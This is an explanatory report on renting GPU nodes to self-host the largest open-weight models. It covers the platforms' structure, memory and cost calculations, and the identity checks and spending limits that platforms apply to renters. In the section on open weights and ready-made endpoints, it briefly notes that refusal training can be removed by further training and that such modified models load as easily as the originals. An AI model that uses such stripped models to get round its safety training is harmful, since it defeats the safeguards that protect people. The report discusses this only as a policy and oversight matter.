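# Renting GPUs to run the largest open-weight models: identity checks, usage rules and what the platforms can see

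## How GPU rental lets people run open-weight models

GPU rental is a branch of cloud computing in which companies sell time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Customers use the machines for rendering, scientific computing, training their own models, and running models trained by others. This last use depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. The largest of these need far more memory than a home computer has, so for most people renting is the only practical way to run them. Rental companies are often the only businesses that deal with the person running the model, and people disagree about how much the companies should find out about that person.

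### Open weights and self-hosting

A trained language model is stored as a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights. A program called an inference engine loads the weights into GPU memory and uses them to turn a prompt into a reply. One common engine, vLLM, is free and open-source. Developers usually post their weights on Hugging Face, a public repository, where the engine can fetch them by name. DataRobot's *Deploy an open-weight model from Hugging Face* shows the usual pattern, in which a ready-packaged copy of vLLM starts up, downloads the model and begins answering requests.

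When a developer keeps a model's weights private, users can reach the model only through servers the developer controls or has approved. Every prompt passes through those servers, so the developer can filter prompts and replies, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. These controls are separate from the model, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the model without them. The copy runs without a network connection, and its developer sees none of the prompts, has no account to close and cannot recall the file.

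Some restraints come with the download, but they are weaker. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can change this behaviour with further training. The licence restricts use legally but not technically. Some developers also require people to request access before downloading the weights. A University of Cambridge course in which students run Meta's Llama 3.1 on a rented GPU instructs them to request access on Hugging Face first, which is usually quick but can take a day or two. *Runpod model serving*, from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, similarly instructs users to accept the model's licence terms and then generate a token that lets the rented machine download the weights. This access check happens only at the download and doesn't show the developer how the model is used afterwards.

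Self-hosting means running a model on a machine whose software the user controls, even if someone else owns the machine. A renter with administrator rights can choose which engine to install, which model to load and whether to put a filter in front of it. The model's developer is not involved, just as it would not be if the renter used their own computer, but renting does involve other companies, which own the hardware and take payment.

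### Platform, host and renter

A typical rental involves three parties. The platform lists GPUs, takes payment and starts workloads. The host owns the physical machine. The renter pays for time on it.

Vast.ai clearly separates these roles. A host installs the company's management software, lists a machine and sets a price. A renter searches the listings by GPU type, memory, network speed and price. RunPod, based in San Francisco, works in a similar way, but the separation is less visible. Stripe, which processes RunPod's payments, says RunPod connects data centres that have spare capacity with companies that need it. Stripe's software splits each payment across the marketplace. A single company can also fill two of the roles, as when a cloud provider rents out its own hardware.

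The renter seldom learns who the host is. *Runpod*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that RunPod shows a region and a choice between "secure" and "community" machines but does not name the company behind the hardware. Several customers told the reviewers that getting a good machine felt like spinning a roulette wheel. *Vast.ai*, their review of another platform, describes a similar problem. They rented a machine in Czechia and had to look up its internet address to guess whose it was, which gave them two candidates. The reviewers complain about reliability, but the anonymity also means that renters mostly rely on the platform to know who owns the computer their data sits on.

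### An ordinary rental

RunPod rents out machines called Pods. Each Pod is a container with one or more GPUs attached. A container is a program packaged with its files that runs in isolation on the host's operating system. RunPod's *Deploy your first Pod* explains the short setup process to newcomers.

The renter creates an account, verifies an email address and chooses a template. The template bundles a container with sensible hardware, storage and networking settings, so the renter does not have to install the usual AI software by hand. The renter then chooses a region (the default is any) and a GPU from a list of those currently available. The container's own disk loses its contents when the Pod stops, and the weights for a large model take a long time to download again, so the renter needs to plan where to keep them. A summary panel shows the hourly cost. The platform prompts renters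 who have not set up payment to add a payment method and buy credit, and then the Pod starts.

Vast.ai's process is similar to RunPod's, but the renter first adds at least $5 to the account and then chooses a particular machine instead of a type of GPU. If the host does not already have the container's files, downloading them can take ten minutes to an hour.

The renter now has an empty computer with a fast GPU. They connect to it through a terminal or a browser notebook and start an inference engine with the name of a model, or use a template that starts the engine automatically. The engine downloads the weights, loads them into GPU memory and opens a network address. The renter's chat window or program sends prompts to that address and gets replies. The renter deletes the machine when finished, because a stopped Pod still incurs a small storage fee.

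Nothing in this calls for much expertise. The Cambridge course sets it as an exercise.

### Four ways to rent, sorted by control

Rental services differ in who chooses the model, who controls the software that runs it, and who owns the machine. Two of the arrangements look the same to the renter except for who owns the machine.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the model | Who controls the software | Who owns the machine | Example |
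|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-owned machine | Renter | Renter, inside the container | An individual or small business | RunPod Community Cloud; many Vast.ai listings |
| Data-centre machine | Renter | Renter, inside the container | A data-centre company | RunPod Secure Cloud; Vast.ai with its Secure Cloud filter on |
| Serverless container | Renter | Renter writes or picks the container; platform starts and stops it | Usually a data-centre company | RunPod Serverless; Modal |
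| Model API | Provider | Provider | Provider or its suppliers | RunPod Public Endpoints |

RunPod's *Choose a Pod* describes Community Cloud as machines from peer-to-peer providers, cheaper and of variable reliability, and Secure Cloud as machines in data centres rated Tier 3 or 4 on the industry's scale for backup power and cooling. It recommends Secure Cloud for sensitive data. Vast.ai lists both kinds of machine in one marketplace, with a filter that shows only those from data-centre partners whose certificates the company has checked. On either kind, the renter gets a container and can put anything in it. RunPod's *Overview* of Pods says renters have full control of the computing environment, but that control extends only to the container. RunPod runs the container software itself, so a renter cannot start more containers inside the first. The operating system underneath belongs to someone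 else, who may be a private individual if the machine is peer-owned. RunPod forbids hosts to inspect what renters run, which suggests that hosts are able to.

With a serverless GPU service, the renter doesn't have to rent a machine that sits idle between requests. The renter supplies a container, which the platform stores. When a request arrives and no copy is running, RunPod starts one by launching the container and loading the model into GPU memory. This delay, called a cold start, is longer for larger models, and the renter pays for it. The copy then answers the request, waits briefly for more, and shuts down. The platform decides when and on which machine the program runs, but the renter still controls what the program is. RunPod's renters can even log in to a running copy to diagnose problems.

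A customer using a model API controls almost nothing except the prompt. RunPod's *Overview* of its Public Endpoints describes models that the company has already deployed, with charges based on their output. The catalogue includes open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and closed ones such as OpenAI's Sora 2, and customers use both in the same way. A model offered through an API can also be withdrawn, which nobody can do to a file on a renter's disk. In September 2026, RunPod told customers in its *Product updates* that an image-editing endpoint would close within two weeks because Google was discontinuing the model behind it.

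Other services roughly fit the same scheme. Modal belongs with the serverless containers. In Modal's *Run OpenAI-compatible LLM inference with Gemma and vLLM*, the customer's code names a Google model, and vLLM downloads the weights from Hugging Face. To use a different model, the customer changes a line of text and perhaps some settings. Modal draws its GPUs from several clouds, so here too the company the customer pays may not own the machine.

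Replicate covers two of the arrangements. It is a model API, because customers can run ready-made models with a line of code, and it also accepts models that customers package themselves. According to Replicate's *Deploy a custom model*, anyone can find and use a public model and pays only for processing time, while a private model is visible only to its owner, who also pays for setup and idle time. When Cloudflare announced plans to bring Replicate's catalogue to its own network, it counted more than 50,000 models and customised versions. Customers who use the ready-made models are still limited to that catalogue, but it is so large that the provider's choice of models restricts them somewhat less than the definition of a model API suggests.

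Hugging Face Inference Endpoints is similar to the serverless containers. The customer picks a machine type and a model from the repository, and Hugging Face runs the model on that machine in a container that it manages or one that the customer supplies.

### A ready-made endpoint for a named model

For someone who wants a private copy of an open-weight model without writing code, the difference between self-hosting and using a model API is less clear in practice than it looks in a table.

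RunPod publishes a guide to running a model without writing the software, seeing the machine or needing to know what a container is. The renter opens the company's library of ready-made packages, chooses the one for vLLM, types in a model's name and presses a button. Some minutes later they have a private web address that accepts prompts in the same format as OpenAI's API. Since July 2026 the screen for creating an endpoint has had a separate route for language models from Hugging Face. In October RunPod added a suggested model, AstaBrief 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, with settings it had tested in advance.

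One could reasonably call this a model API. A company wrote the program, runs it and gives the renter an address. Anything the renter builds on top would work the same if that address led to a Public Endpoint.

But running one of these packages is better classed as self-hosting, because the renter can change the model and the software without asking anyone. The vLLM package accepts most models on Hugging Face, and RunPod's *Overview* of it lists Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek among them. A renter can enter the name of a model that a stranger has retrained to stop refusing requests as easily as the name of the original. They can also change the engine's settings, or modify a copy of the package's public source code and run that instead. The billing also fits self-hosting, since the renter pays for the time the machine runs, whereas a Public Endpoint charges for output. Many of these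 packages will also run as a Pod, and RunPod's *Overview* of the library offers both options from the same page. It would be odd to count the same program as self-hosted under one option and as somebody else's service under the other. The Berkman Klein Center, which uses a standard vLLM template of this kind, says that it hosts the models.

So the category depends on who has the power to choose, even when the renter accepts every default. Self-hosting may once have kept out people who could not set up a server, but now they only need to fill in a form. Unlike a hand-built container, which might not give the platform the model's name, the template does, because the name is typed into one of the platform's own settings.

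### The size and shape of the market

RunPod is the easiest of these companies to measure. Stripe reported in 2026 that RunPod had more than $120 million in annual recurring revenue, and Nanos and colleagues put its fleet at over 20,000 GPUs. On its *Get Started Today* page, RunPod claims more than a million developers and over 175,000 community templates. Those are marketing figures, and the million may well include developers who signed up once and never came back.

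The number of competitors is harder to pin down. viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), a report from a commercial directory, counted 588 operators selling GPU computing in July 2026:

| How the operator gets its GPUs | Operators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs its own infrastructure | 375 | 64% |
| Resells capacity from elsewhere | 76 | 13% |
| Marketplace for other owners' machines | 32 | 5% |
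| Not yet classified | 105 | 18% |

A second count in the same report, by type of business, lists 53 GPU marketplaces, so the directory has no settled figure for companies like Vast.ai. The report also describes 431 of the 588 operators as selling computing that sits on someone else's capacity, but these are the operators that do not run their own network. A company can own its GPUs and still buy its internet connection from someone else, so the figure is compatible with the table, in which 375 operators run their own infrastructure. The directory counts companies regardless of size, so its figures do not show whether ten of them do nearly all the business. Renters do have hundreds of companies to choose from, and 339 operators list the H100, a standard data-centre GPU for large models.

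Peer-owned machines have lost some ground in this market. RunPod's *Community Cloud host program* confirms that Community Cloud no longer accepts new hosts, though existing hosts may continue and renters may still use their machines. Plushcap's *February 2026 Summaries* (2026), a third-party digest of company blogs, dates the announcement to 24 February 2026. It says RunPod did this because customers increasingly wanted infrastructure with formal certificates, such as those for handling medical records, and because Secure Cloud had grown enough to offer the range of GPUs that once required hobbyists' machines. It also says that no particular incident prompted the decision and that RunPod has set no date for closing Community Cloud altogether.

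The change affects who can supply machines but not renters' access. RunPod's machines now come from a closed group of existing hosts and a set of data-centre companies. Vast.ai still invites anyone with suitable hardware to become a host.

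## Memory, hardware and hourly cost

How many GPUs a renter needs depends mainly on memory. A model answers at a useful speed only if its weights sit in the GPUs' own memory, which is far faster than a computer's ordinary memory and comes in much smaller amounts. Anyone can estimate the requirement before renting:

> memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + key-value cache + overhead

The first term is the memory the weights take up. A parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, so a billion parameters at 8 bits take one gigabyte (GB).

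The key-value cache is the working memory for a conversation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the conversation, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and uses them to pick the next token. The engine stores these numbers because recomputing them at every step would be very slow. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and an engine serving ten people at once needs room for ten conversations. Overhead is everything else the engine holds in memory, such as intermediate results.

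The weights of very large models take up most of the memory, but the cache can still affect which machine is needed. vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, a set-up guide for a mid-sized model, puts the weights at about 134 GB. They fit on a single B200, a recent data-centre GPU with 180 GB, but leave little room for the cache when a conversation reaches the model's limit of about 256,000 tokens. The guide recommends eight H200s instead.

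### A worked example: DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Newer models have since overtaken it, but the memory it requires is easy to calculate. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek published in 8-bit form, so the weights take about 671 GB.

The best consumer graphics cards are nowhere near that. Vast.ai's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026) lists the RTX 4090 with 24 GB and the RTX 5090 with 32 GB, and it would take 21 of the latter to hold R1's weights and nothing else. A node of eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB, which is 31 GB short. A node of eight H200s, with 141 GB each, has 1,128 GB and leaves about 457 GB for the cache and overhead. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* accordingly gives eight H200s as the default configuration. (Hugging Face lists the model at 685 billion parameters. As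 SemiAnalysis explains, the extra 14 billion belong to an add-on module that predicts several tokens at once. They don't change which machine is big enough.)

Quantisation means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, R1's weights take up about 336 GB, which leaves about 300 GB free on the eight H100s that were previously too small. NVIDIA publishes a 4-bit version of R1. The model needed a whole node when it came out, but vLLM (2026) reported running a 4-bit R1 on two of NVIDIA's newer GB300 GPUs, which have 288 GB each.

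Rounding the numbers reduces accuracy somewhat, though at 4 bits the loss seems small for most uses. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, is almost the same size as R1 and comes in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. According to vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the 8-bit version needs eight H200s and the 4-bit version needs four B200s. Mistral says the two perform similarly, except that the 4-bit version gets worse on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens and slightly worse on images. The 4-bit version is therefore good enough for short questions and halves the memory, but the 8-bit version is probably worth paying for when the input is a long contract or a large codebase.

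### Why the unused parts still take up memory

R1, like most of the largest open-weight models, is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many layers contain a large number of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router inside each of these layers selects only a few experts to process each token. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token.

Using only some of the experts for each token saves a lot of computation but no memory. The next token may need different experts, which aren't selected until the model reaches that token. If the missing experts were on a disk, generation would have to pause at every token while they loaded. The total number of parameters therefore determines how much memory the renter needs, and the number in use at once has more effect on speed.

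### The largest open-weight models of late 2026

R1 is small by current standards. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Each token uses 16 of its 896 experts, or 104 billion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's official model description, *Kimi K3*. In October the company released K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the same model with much more training. The weights came out in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). K3.1 Pro has more parameters than any other open model, according to a Chinese news report (刘, *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, 2026), which would make it larger than DeepSeek's current releases.

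Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from an early stage of its fine-tuning, so the 4-bit version is the original and there is no better 8-bit version. At half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,400 GB. The published files are larger, at about 1,560 GB, because some parts of the model stay at 16 bits. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, gives the same size for K3.1 Pro.

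That rules out most nodes. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, and eight B200s have 1,440 GB by RunPod's specification or 1,536 GB by Vast.ai's, so neither set has enough. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves roughly 740 GB for everything else. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives the minimum as eight GB300s (the same GPU paired with NVIDIA's own processor) or eight of AMD's MI350X or MI355X chips. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page worked out the same minimum and found that a setup using B200s would need sixteen.

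Moonshot recommends many more accelerators, at least 64. But that advice suits a company with many customers, and Spheron has run K3.1 Pro on a single node of eight B300s. K3's design also keeps the cache small. In 69 of its 93 layers, the model stores a running summary of the conversation instead of a separate entry for each token, so only the other 24 layers need more memory as the conversation gets longer.

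Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights Mistral released in late October 2026, is easier to fit. The weights would take about 1,000 GB at 8 bits, which would barely fit on eight H200s and leave little memory for conversations. At 4 bits, they would take about 500 GB and fit on eight H100s.

| Machine | GPU memory | R1 at 8 bits (671 GB) | Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits (1,000 GB) | Kimi K3.1 Pro as published (1,560 GB) |
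|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | No | No | No |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | Only at 4 bits | Only at 4 bits | No |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | Yes | Barely | No |
| Eight B200s | 1,440 GB | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Getting by without a data-centre node

People run very large models at home using methods that work up to a point. One is to quantise the model much more heavily. quochuydev's *Kimi K2.5* lists an earlier Kimi model at about 1,090 GB at 8 bits and 247 GB at an average of 1.8 bits. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values and 4 bits can distinguish 16, but 1.8 bits can distinguish only three or four, so the loss of quality will probably be heavier than the mild one Mistral reports at 4 bits. Even at 1.8 bits, K3 would take about 630 GB.

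Another method is offloading, which keeps most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and only the most heavily used parts on the GPU. Ordinary memory is cheaper and comes in larger amounts, but it is slow. To write one token, the machine has to read every parameter that the token uses, so its top speed is the memory's bandwidth divided by the size of those parameters. R1 at 4 bits uses 18.5 GB per token. A desktop's ordinary memory delivers roughly 100 GB a second, which allows about five tokens a second at best. K3 uses 52 GB per token, which would allow about two tokens a second if the desktop had room for the model. An H200 reads its memory at 4,800 GB a second.

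Large-memory desktops are a better compromise. Apple has sold a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory that the processor and GPU share, and a memory bandwidth of about 800 GB a second. It can hold R1 at 4 bits and generate at most around 40 tokens a second. K3 doesn't fit on a single Mac Studio, even at 1.8 bits.

Actual speeds are lower than these ceilings, sometimes much lower. The hardware company OpenZeka tested K3 on a DGX B300, an NVIDIA server with eight B300s, and measured 9.5 milliseconds between tokens under light load, or about 105 tokens a second. By the same calculation as above, the server's ceiling is over 1,200 tokens a second. The gap is partly due to the time the eight GPUs spend exchanging results.

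K3 and R1 both generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so five tokens a second can mean a long wait, even though it is close to a comfortable reading speed. If a hard question takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that stage lasts more than half an hour at five tokens a second and about a minute and a half on the DGX B300.

Many people who say they run R1 at home are running one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. One of these has 8 billion parameters and carries R1's name. It takes about 8 GB of memory at 8 bits and fits easily on a gaming card, but it is far less capable than R1.

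### What a node costs to rent

RunPod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* gives a price per GPU, which in late November 2026 worked out as follows for a node of eight on its Secure Cloud:

| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Node, one hour | Node, four-hour evening | Node, 30 days without a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | $4.39 | $35.12 | $140 | $25,286 |
| H200 | $5.29 | $42.32 | $169 | $30,470 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $63.92 | $256 | $46,022 |
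| B300 | $8.99 | $71.92 | $288 | $51,782 |

Renting GPUs to run the largest open-weight model costs about $72 an hour, if a node is available and the account's spending limit allows it. Running R1 in its original form costs $42 an hour, and running the 4-bit version on two B300s costs $18.

Renters also pay for the node while the model's weights download. K3.1 Pro's 1,560 GB take about 20 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, which costs $25 on a B300 node, and three and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second, which costs $250. Anyone who expects to rent again can keep the files on RunPod's network storage for $80 to $110 a month.

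Choosing the wrong GPU can also be expensive. Running K3 on sixteen B200s requires linking two nodes, and RunPod charges more for GPUs in linked clusters. The total is $153 an hour, more than twice the price of the eight B300s that would do the same job.

Serverless GPUs save money on idle time but cost more per hour. RunPod charges $11.99 an hour for a serverless B300, a third more than for one in a Pod, so for small models serverless is cheaper if the GPU is busy less than three quarters of the time. But K3 has to load 1.5 terabytes of weights at each cold start, so someone who sends a question every half hour could easily spend more on loading the model than on generating answers.

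On RunPod's peer-owned Community Cloud, H200s start at $3.59 an hour. CostBench's *All Vast.ai Plans & Pricing*, a third-party listing, showed hourly prices in August 2026 starting at $1.92 for H100s, $3.93 for H200s and $5.94 for B200s. Eight H200s at the Vast.ai rate would cost about $31 an hour, but these are the lowest offers, and a host with eight linked GPUs free at the same time may well charge more.

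These figures will go out of date quickly, and older guides to self-hosting tend to quote prices that are no longer available. Lately, prices have been rising. Vast.ai's guide recorded RunPod's prices on 20 July 2026, when an H100 cost $2.99 an hour and a B200 $5.89. Four months later, the H100 cost 47% more and the B200 36% more. Prices rose even faster in the spring, when the B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, according to Tunguz, a venture investor who follows a price index published by the firm Ornn. Tunguz links the jumps to major new AI model releases, which increase demand for the newest chips.

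### Cost per million tokens

Companies that sell access to a model usually charge per million tokens, so converting the rental price to the same unit shows whether self-hosting saves money. The result depends almost entirely on how heavily the node is used.

A single user who rents eight B300s at $71.92 an hour and keeps K3 writing without a pause gets about 105 tokens a second, or 380,000 an hour, which comes to $190 per million tokens. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, roughly doubled the speed in OpenZeka's tests and would cut the cost to about $96 per million. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 118 to 370 tokens a second for each user, though on sixteen GPUs.

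Serving many requests at once lowers the price per token. The GPUs can read a set of weights from memory once and use it for dozens of conversations, so total output rises much faster than cost. In a test with very short prompts and answers, OpenZeka ran 64 requests in parallel and measured between 1,759 and 1,863 tokens a second in total, which brings the price down to about $11 per million tokens. Lambda, another GPU cloud company, ran a test closer to real work on the smaller Kimi K2.6, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 2,000. A node of eight B200s produced 1,408 output tokens a second, which at RunPod's price is about $12.60 per million.

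Moonshot's own API charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 in July, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese columnist's account of what the free model costs to run. To match that price, a renter would have to generate about 1,330 tokens a second on the node continuously, around three quarters of the highest rate OpenZeka measured. A company with steady traffic might manage that, but one person typing prompts could not.

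Some published figures are much lower. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* puts the cost at $0.10 per million tokens, based on a measured 6,083 tokens a second from each GPU. The test covered a very different situation, simulating many coding agents working at once. Such agents spend most of their tokens reading files, which is much cheaper than writing, and the total almost certainly counts both. The figure also assumes the prices that the biggest cloud companies pay, which works out at about $2.20 per GPU-hour. At RunPod's $8.99, the same throughput would cost $0.41 per million tokens.

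For an individual, then, renting a node to chat with K3 is a poor way to save money. Someone who does it anyway probably wants the privacy or control of self-hosting. Researchers who need to examine the model's internals have to run it themselves, because an API returns only the output.

### Renting or buying

Buying the hardware makes sense only for people who will use it nearly all the time. 快刀青衣 estimates that the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends would cost over 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a home's electricity supply can deliver. That is around $38,000 and 700 watts per accelerator. The wattage matches an H100 or H200, so eight of either would cost about $300,000. A node of B300s would cost more.

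The $300,000 that a machine with eight H200s costs would rent one from RunPod for about 7,100 hours. A business that ran it day and night would spend that much on rent in ten months. After that, owning is cheaper, not counting the owner's electricity, cooling and repairs, but the largest open-weight model may no longer fit on the machine. Someone who bought eight H200s to run R1 could not load K3 on them eighteen months later. A person who rented for four hours every evening would take almost five years to spend $300,000.

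Eight such GPUs also draw 5.6 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household socket can supply. Vast.ai's *Kimi K3* argues for renting because a B300 node is too expensive for many teams to own, and it offers templates that start K3 on suitable machines.

Running such a model costs far less than training it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs for about two months. At RunPod's cluster price for B200s, that would cost roughly $55 million. Running the finished model takes eight GPUs and costs $42 an hour, so a rule that applies only above some amount of training compute would not cover this kind of rental.

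## What platforms check about renters and hosts

A node that runs the largest open-weight model costs about $72 an hour, which many people could afford for an evening, so access depends partly on what platforms require of new customers. Most ask for an email address and a payment method. Few ask renters for an identity document, although RunPod and Vast.ai both check the hosts who supply the machines much more closely than they check renters.

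### What each check establishes

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a company collects and verifies a customer's legal identity before or during service. The term comes from banking. Cloud companies also use "verification" for much lighter checks, some of which don't establish a legal identity.

The lightest check is email verification. The platform sends a link, and clicking it shows that the person signing up can read mail at that address. This gives the platform somewhere to send bills and warnings, but it doesn't confirm the person's name, because an address can be in any name and one person can have dozens.

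Phone numbers are harder to collect in bulk, and the phone company often has a name on file. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sends a code to each new customer's phone in a step it calls "Identity verification". Entering the code proves that the customer has the phone, but it doesn't show AWS whose name is on the phone contract. AWS also uses the number to confirm who owns the account.

Banks generally have to identify the people they issue cards to, so a working payment card links the renter's account to somebody in a bank's records, but the platform can't read those records. When a bank declines a card, RunPod tells the renter to ask the bank why, because payment processors don't pass on the specific reason. Vast.ai never handles the card number, which goes straight to Stripe. The platform sees only that a bank approved the charge, and the billing details the renter typed in.

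Some companies still describe checking payment details as an identity check. The cloud provider DigitalOcean says in *Payment Methods*, last reviewed in March 2026, that it uses payment information to "verify your identity" and so keep out spammers and bots. Requiring a card keeps them out fairly well, because a spammer who wants a thousand accounts needs a supply of working cards, even if DigitalOcean doesn't know who the spammer is.

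Cryptocurrency payments don't carry a name, but the company that processes them may ask for one. As of September 2026, RunPod tells renters in its *Billing overview* to complete "any required KYC verification" before their first crypto payment, which leaves open whether a given renter will be checked. That can depend on the merchant as well as the processor. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency company, told merchants in 2024 that they could ask it to accept payments only from KYC-verified balances. A processor that verifies the payer, like a bank, knows who the renter is, though the platform may not.

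A government identity document is the first check on this scale that produces a verified legal name. Companies often pair it with a liveness check, in which the customer looks into a camera to show that a real person is present. The *Terms of Service* of MicroDC, a small GPU marketplace, require both from every host and renter, as well as email and phone confirmation, which together amount to a full KYC check in the banking sense.

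Verifying a business also requires confirming that the company exists and finding out who owns or controls it. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines these "beneficial owners" as individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25 percent of it. An ownership check could reveal a foreign parent company or a silent majority shareholder, which an employee's passport would not. Business verification takes the most work of these checks, and GPU marketplaces apply it mainly to the companies that supply the hardware.

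### What renters have to provide

Requirements differ by platform and don't always correspond to company size. Clore.ai, a GPU marketplace, takes only cryptocurrency, according to its *FAQ*. Modal, a serverless GPU service, sets out its terms in *Billing*. Latitude.sh, which rents out servers, limits what new customers can do until they pass its checks, according to its *Verifying your account*. The table lists these three platforms and four others alphabetically.

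| Platform | What a new customer provides | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Email address, contact details, payment method, billing address, code sent by phone | Undated |
| Clore.ai | Verified email address, deposit in cryptocurrency | Undated |
| DigitalOcean | Payment method, with a small prepayment if it is PayPal | March 2026 |
| Latitude.sh | Credit card with a temporary $5 hold, then either a government ID or $100 of credit; sometimes a phone check | Undated |
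| Modal | Payment method on file, entered on a page that Stripe hosts | November 2026 |
| RunPod | Verified email address; prepaid credit by card or cryptocurrency, or an invoice for sums over $5,000 | September 2026 |
| Vast.ai | Verified email address; at least $5 of prepaid credit by card, BitPay or Crypto.com | Undated |

At Latitude.sh, a customer who has added a card can finish verification by uploading a government ID through Stripe Identity, Stripe's document-checking service, or by buying $100 of credit, which can be paid for in cryptocurrency. Since the purchase can replace the ID, the rule must be meant to make it too expensive to open hundreds of throwaway accounts for abuse, rather than to establish who each customer is. This is consistent with Latitude.sh's stated purpose of keeping the platform secure and avoiding abuse. In rare cases, its staff also review an account by hand.

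Other platforms also ask for identity documents, but usually after something has looked wrong. DigitalOcean has asked customers whose accounts its systems flagged to send a photograph of themselves holding a government ID, to check that they were the person named on the payment card. An account could be flagged if, for example, the card's billing address was on a different continent from the customer's apparent location. Most customers never got the request.

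RunPod customers who want to pay more than $5,000 by invoice have to contact the sales team, so a RunPod employee deals with them directly and presumably learns which company they work for. Everyone else can go from sign-up to a running machine without speaking to anybody. RunPod's *Rent a cloud GPU. Any model. Under 30 seconds* advertises "no sales calls" and lets people look around without a credit card.

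Platforms have a commercial reason to avoid ID checks, which would make some customers give up partway through. In Stripe's account of its work for RunPod, Greg Wester, a principal product manager at RunPod, complains that "every point of friction in the payment flow is a growth bottleneck". RunPod had bought tools that retry payments banks had wrongly declined, and 95.5% of its payments went through in the year to February 2026. A company that works this hard to recover a small share of its payments is unlikely to add an ID check voluntarily. MicroDC has chosen to require one, but it is small and little known, so its terms are weak evidence of how many renters would accept the same demand from RunPod.

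### Spending limits as a second gate

Most platforms also cap how much a new customer can use, then raise the cap as the customer pays bills. The cap can be a bigger obstacle than the sign-up form for anyone who wants to rent a whole node.

RunPod limits each account's total spending to $80 an hour by default. Eight B300s, the most expensive node on its price list, cost $71.92 an hour as Pods in late November 2026, so a new account can rent any single eight-GPU node, including the one that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro, without asking for a higher limit. RunPod requires the renter to have enough credit for the first hour before it starts a Pod.

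However, a rise of only 11% from the November price of a B300 would bring eight of them to $80 an hour, or $10 each. RunPod's B200 price rose by 36% in the four months before November. After another increase of that size, renters would have to ask the support team before running the largest open-weight model, even if nobody at RunPod had decided to require this. If prices fell, $80 would cover more computing.

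The limit also applies to serverless use, for which RunPod charges more. Eight serverless B300s cost $95.92 an hour and eight B200s cost $86.32, both over the limit, while eight H200s cost $55.92. A new customer can therefore run K3.1 Pro on eight B300s in a Pod but not in a serverless endpoint, even though the model, the chips and any harm someone could do with them are the same.

The mismatch makes sense given what the limit is for. RunPod describes the limit as protection against unexpected charges from a badly configured or runaway program. It probably also protects RunPod by capping how much GPU time someone can use on a stolen card before the owner notices. It only loosely restrains determined customers with money, because it caps the rate of spending and not the total. An account that stays just under $80 an hour can spend about $57,600 in 30 days.

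RunPod raises the limit automatically as an account builds up a history. A customer who can't wait has to contact support and describe the use case. RunPod also caps how many copies of a program a serverless customer can run at once, and it raises that cap with the account balance. It allows up to 30 copies for a balance of $300 or more and sends requests for more than 60 to its support team.

Other companies set different limits on new customers. A new Latitude.sh account has a $100 spending limit on hourly plans, which rises to $500 with consistent payments. The $100 limit appears to be a running total, in which case it would pay for less than an hour and a half of a node at RunPod's B300 price. According to Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product*, customers on its free Starter plan can use up to ten GPUs at once, which is enough for a node of eight. They also get $30 of free credit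 a month, which pays for about 25 minutes of eight B300s, and loading a model as large as K3.1 Pro would use much of that time. After that, the largest monthly budget a customer can set depends on the charges they have already paid, according to Modal's *Budgets*.

DigitalOcean sorts its customers into five "trust tiers". According to DigitalOcean's *How to View Resource Limits for Teams*, which the company last reviewed in November 2026, the tiers limit how many of each product a team can use, including GPU machines. Teams move up as they pay their invoices, or immediately if they prepay between $50 and $4,000. Prepayment is a reasonable way to move up because the tiers reflect confidence that the customer will pay.

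The large clouds limit hardware more directly. AWS sets a quota of virtual processors for each family of machines, and an eight-GPU P5 machine uses 192 of them. A customer with a smaller quota has to request an increase before starting the machine. Google Cloud gives new customers $300 of credit but doesn't let them add GPUs or request a larger quota during the free trial. Free GPU time would otherwise attract people who open one trial account after another.

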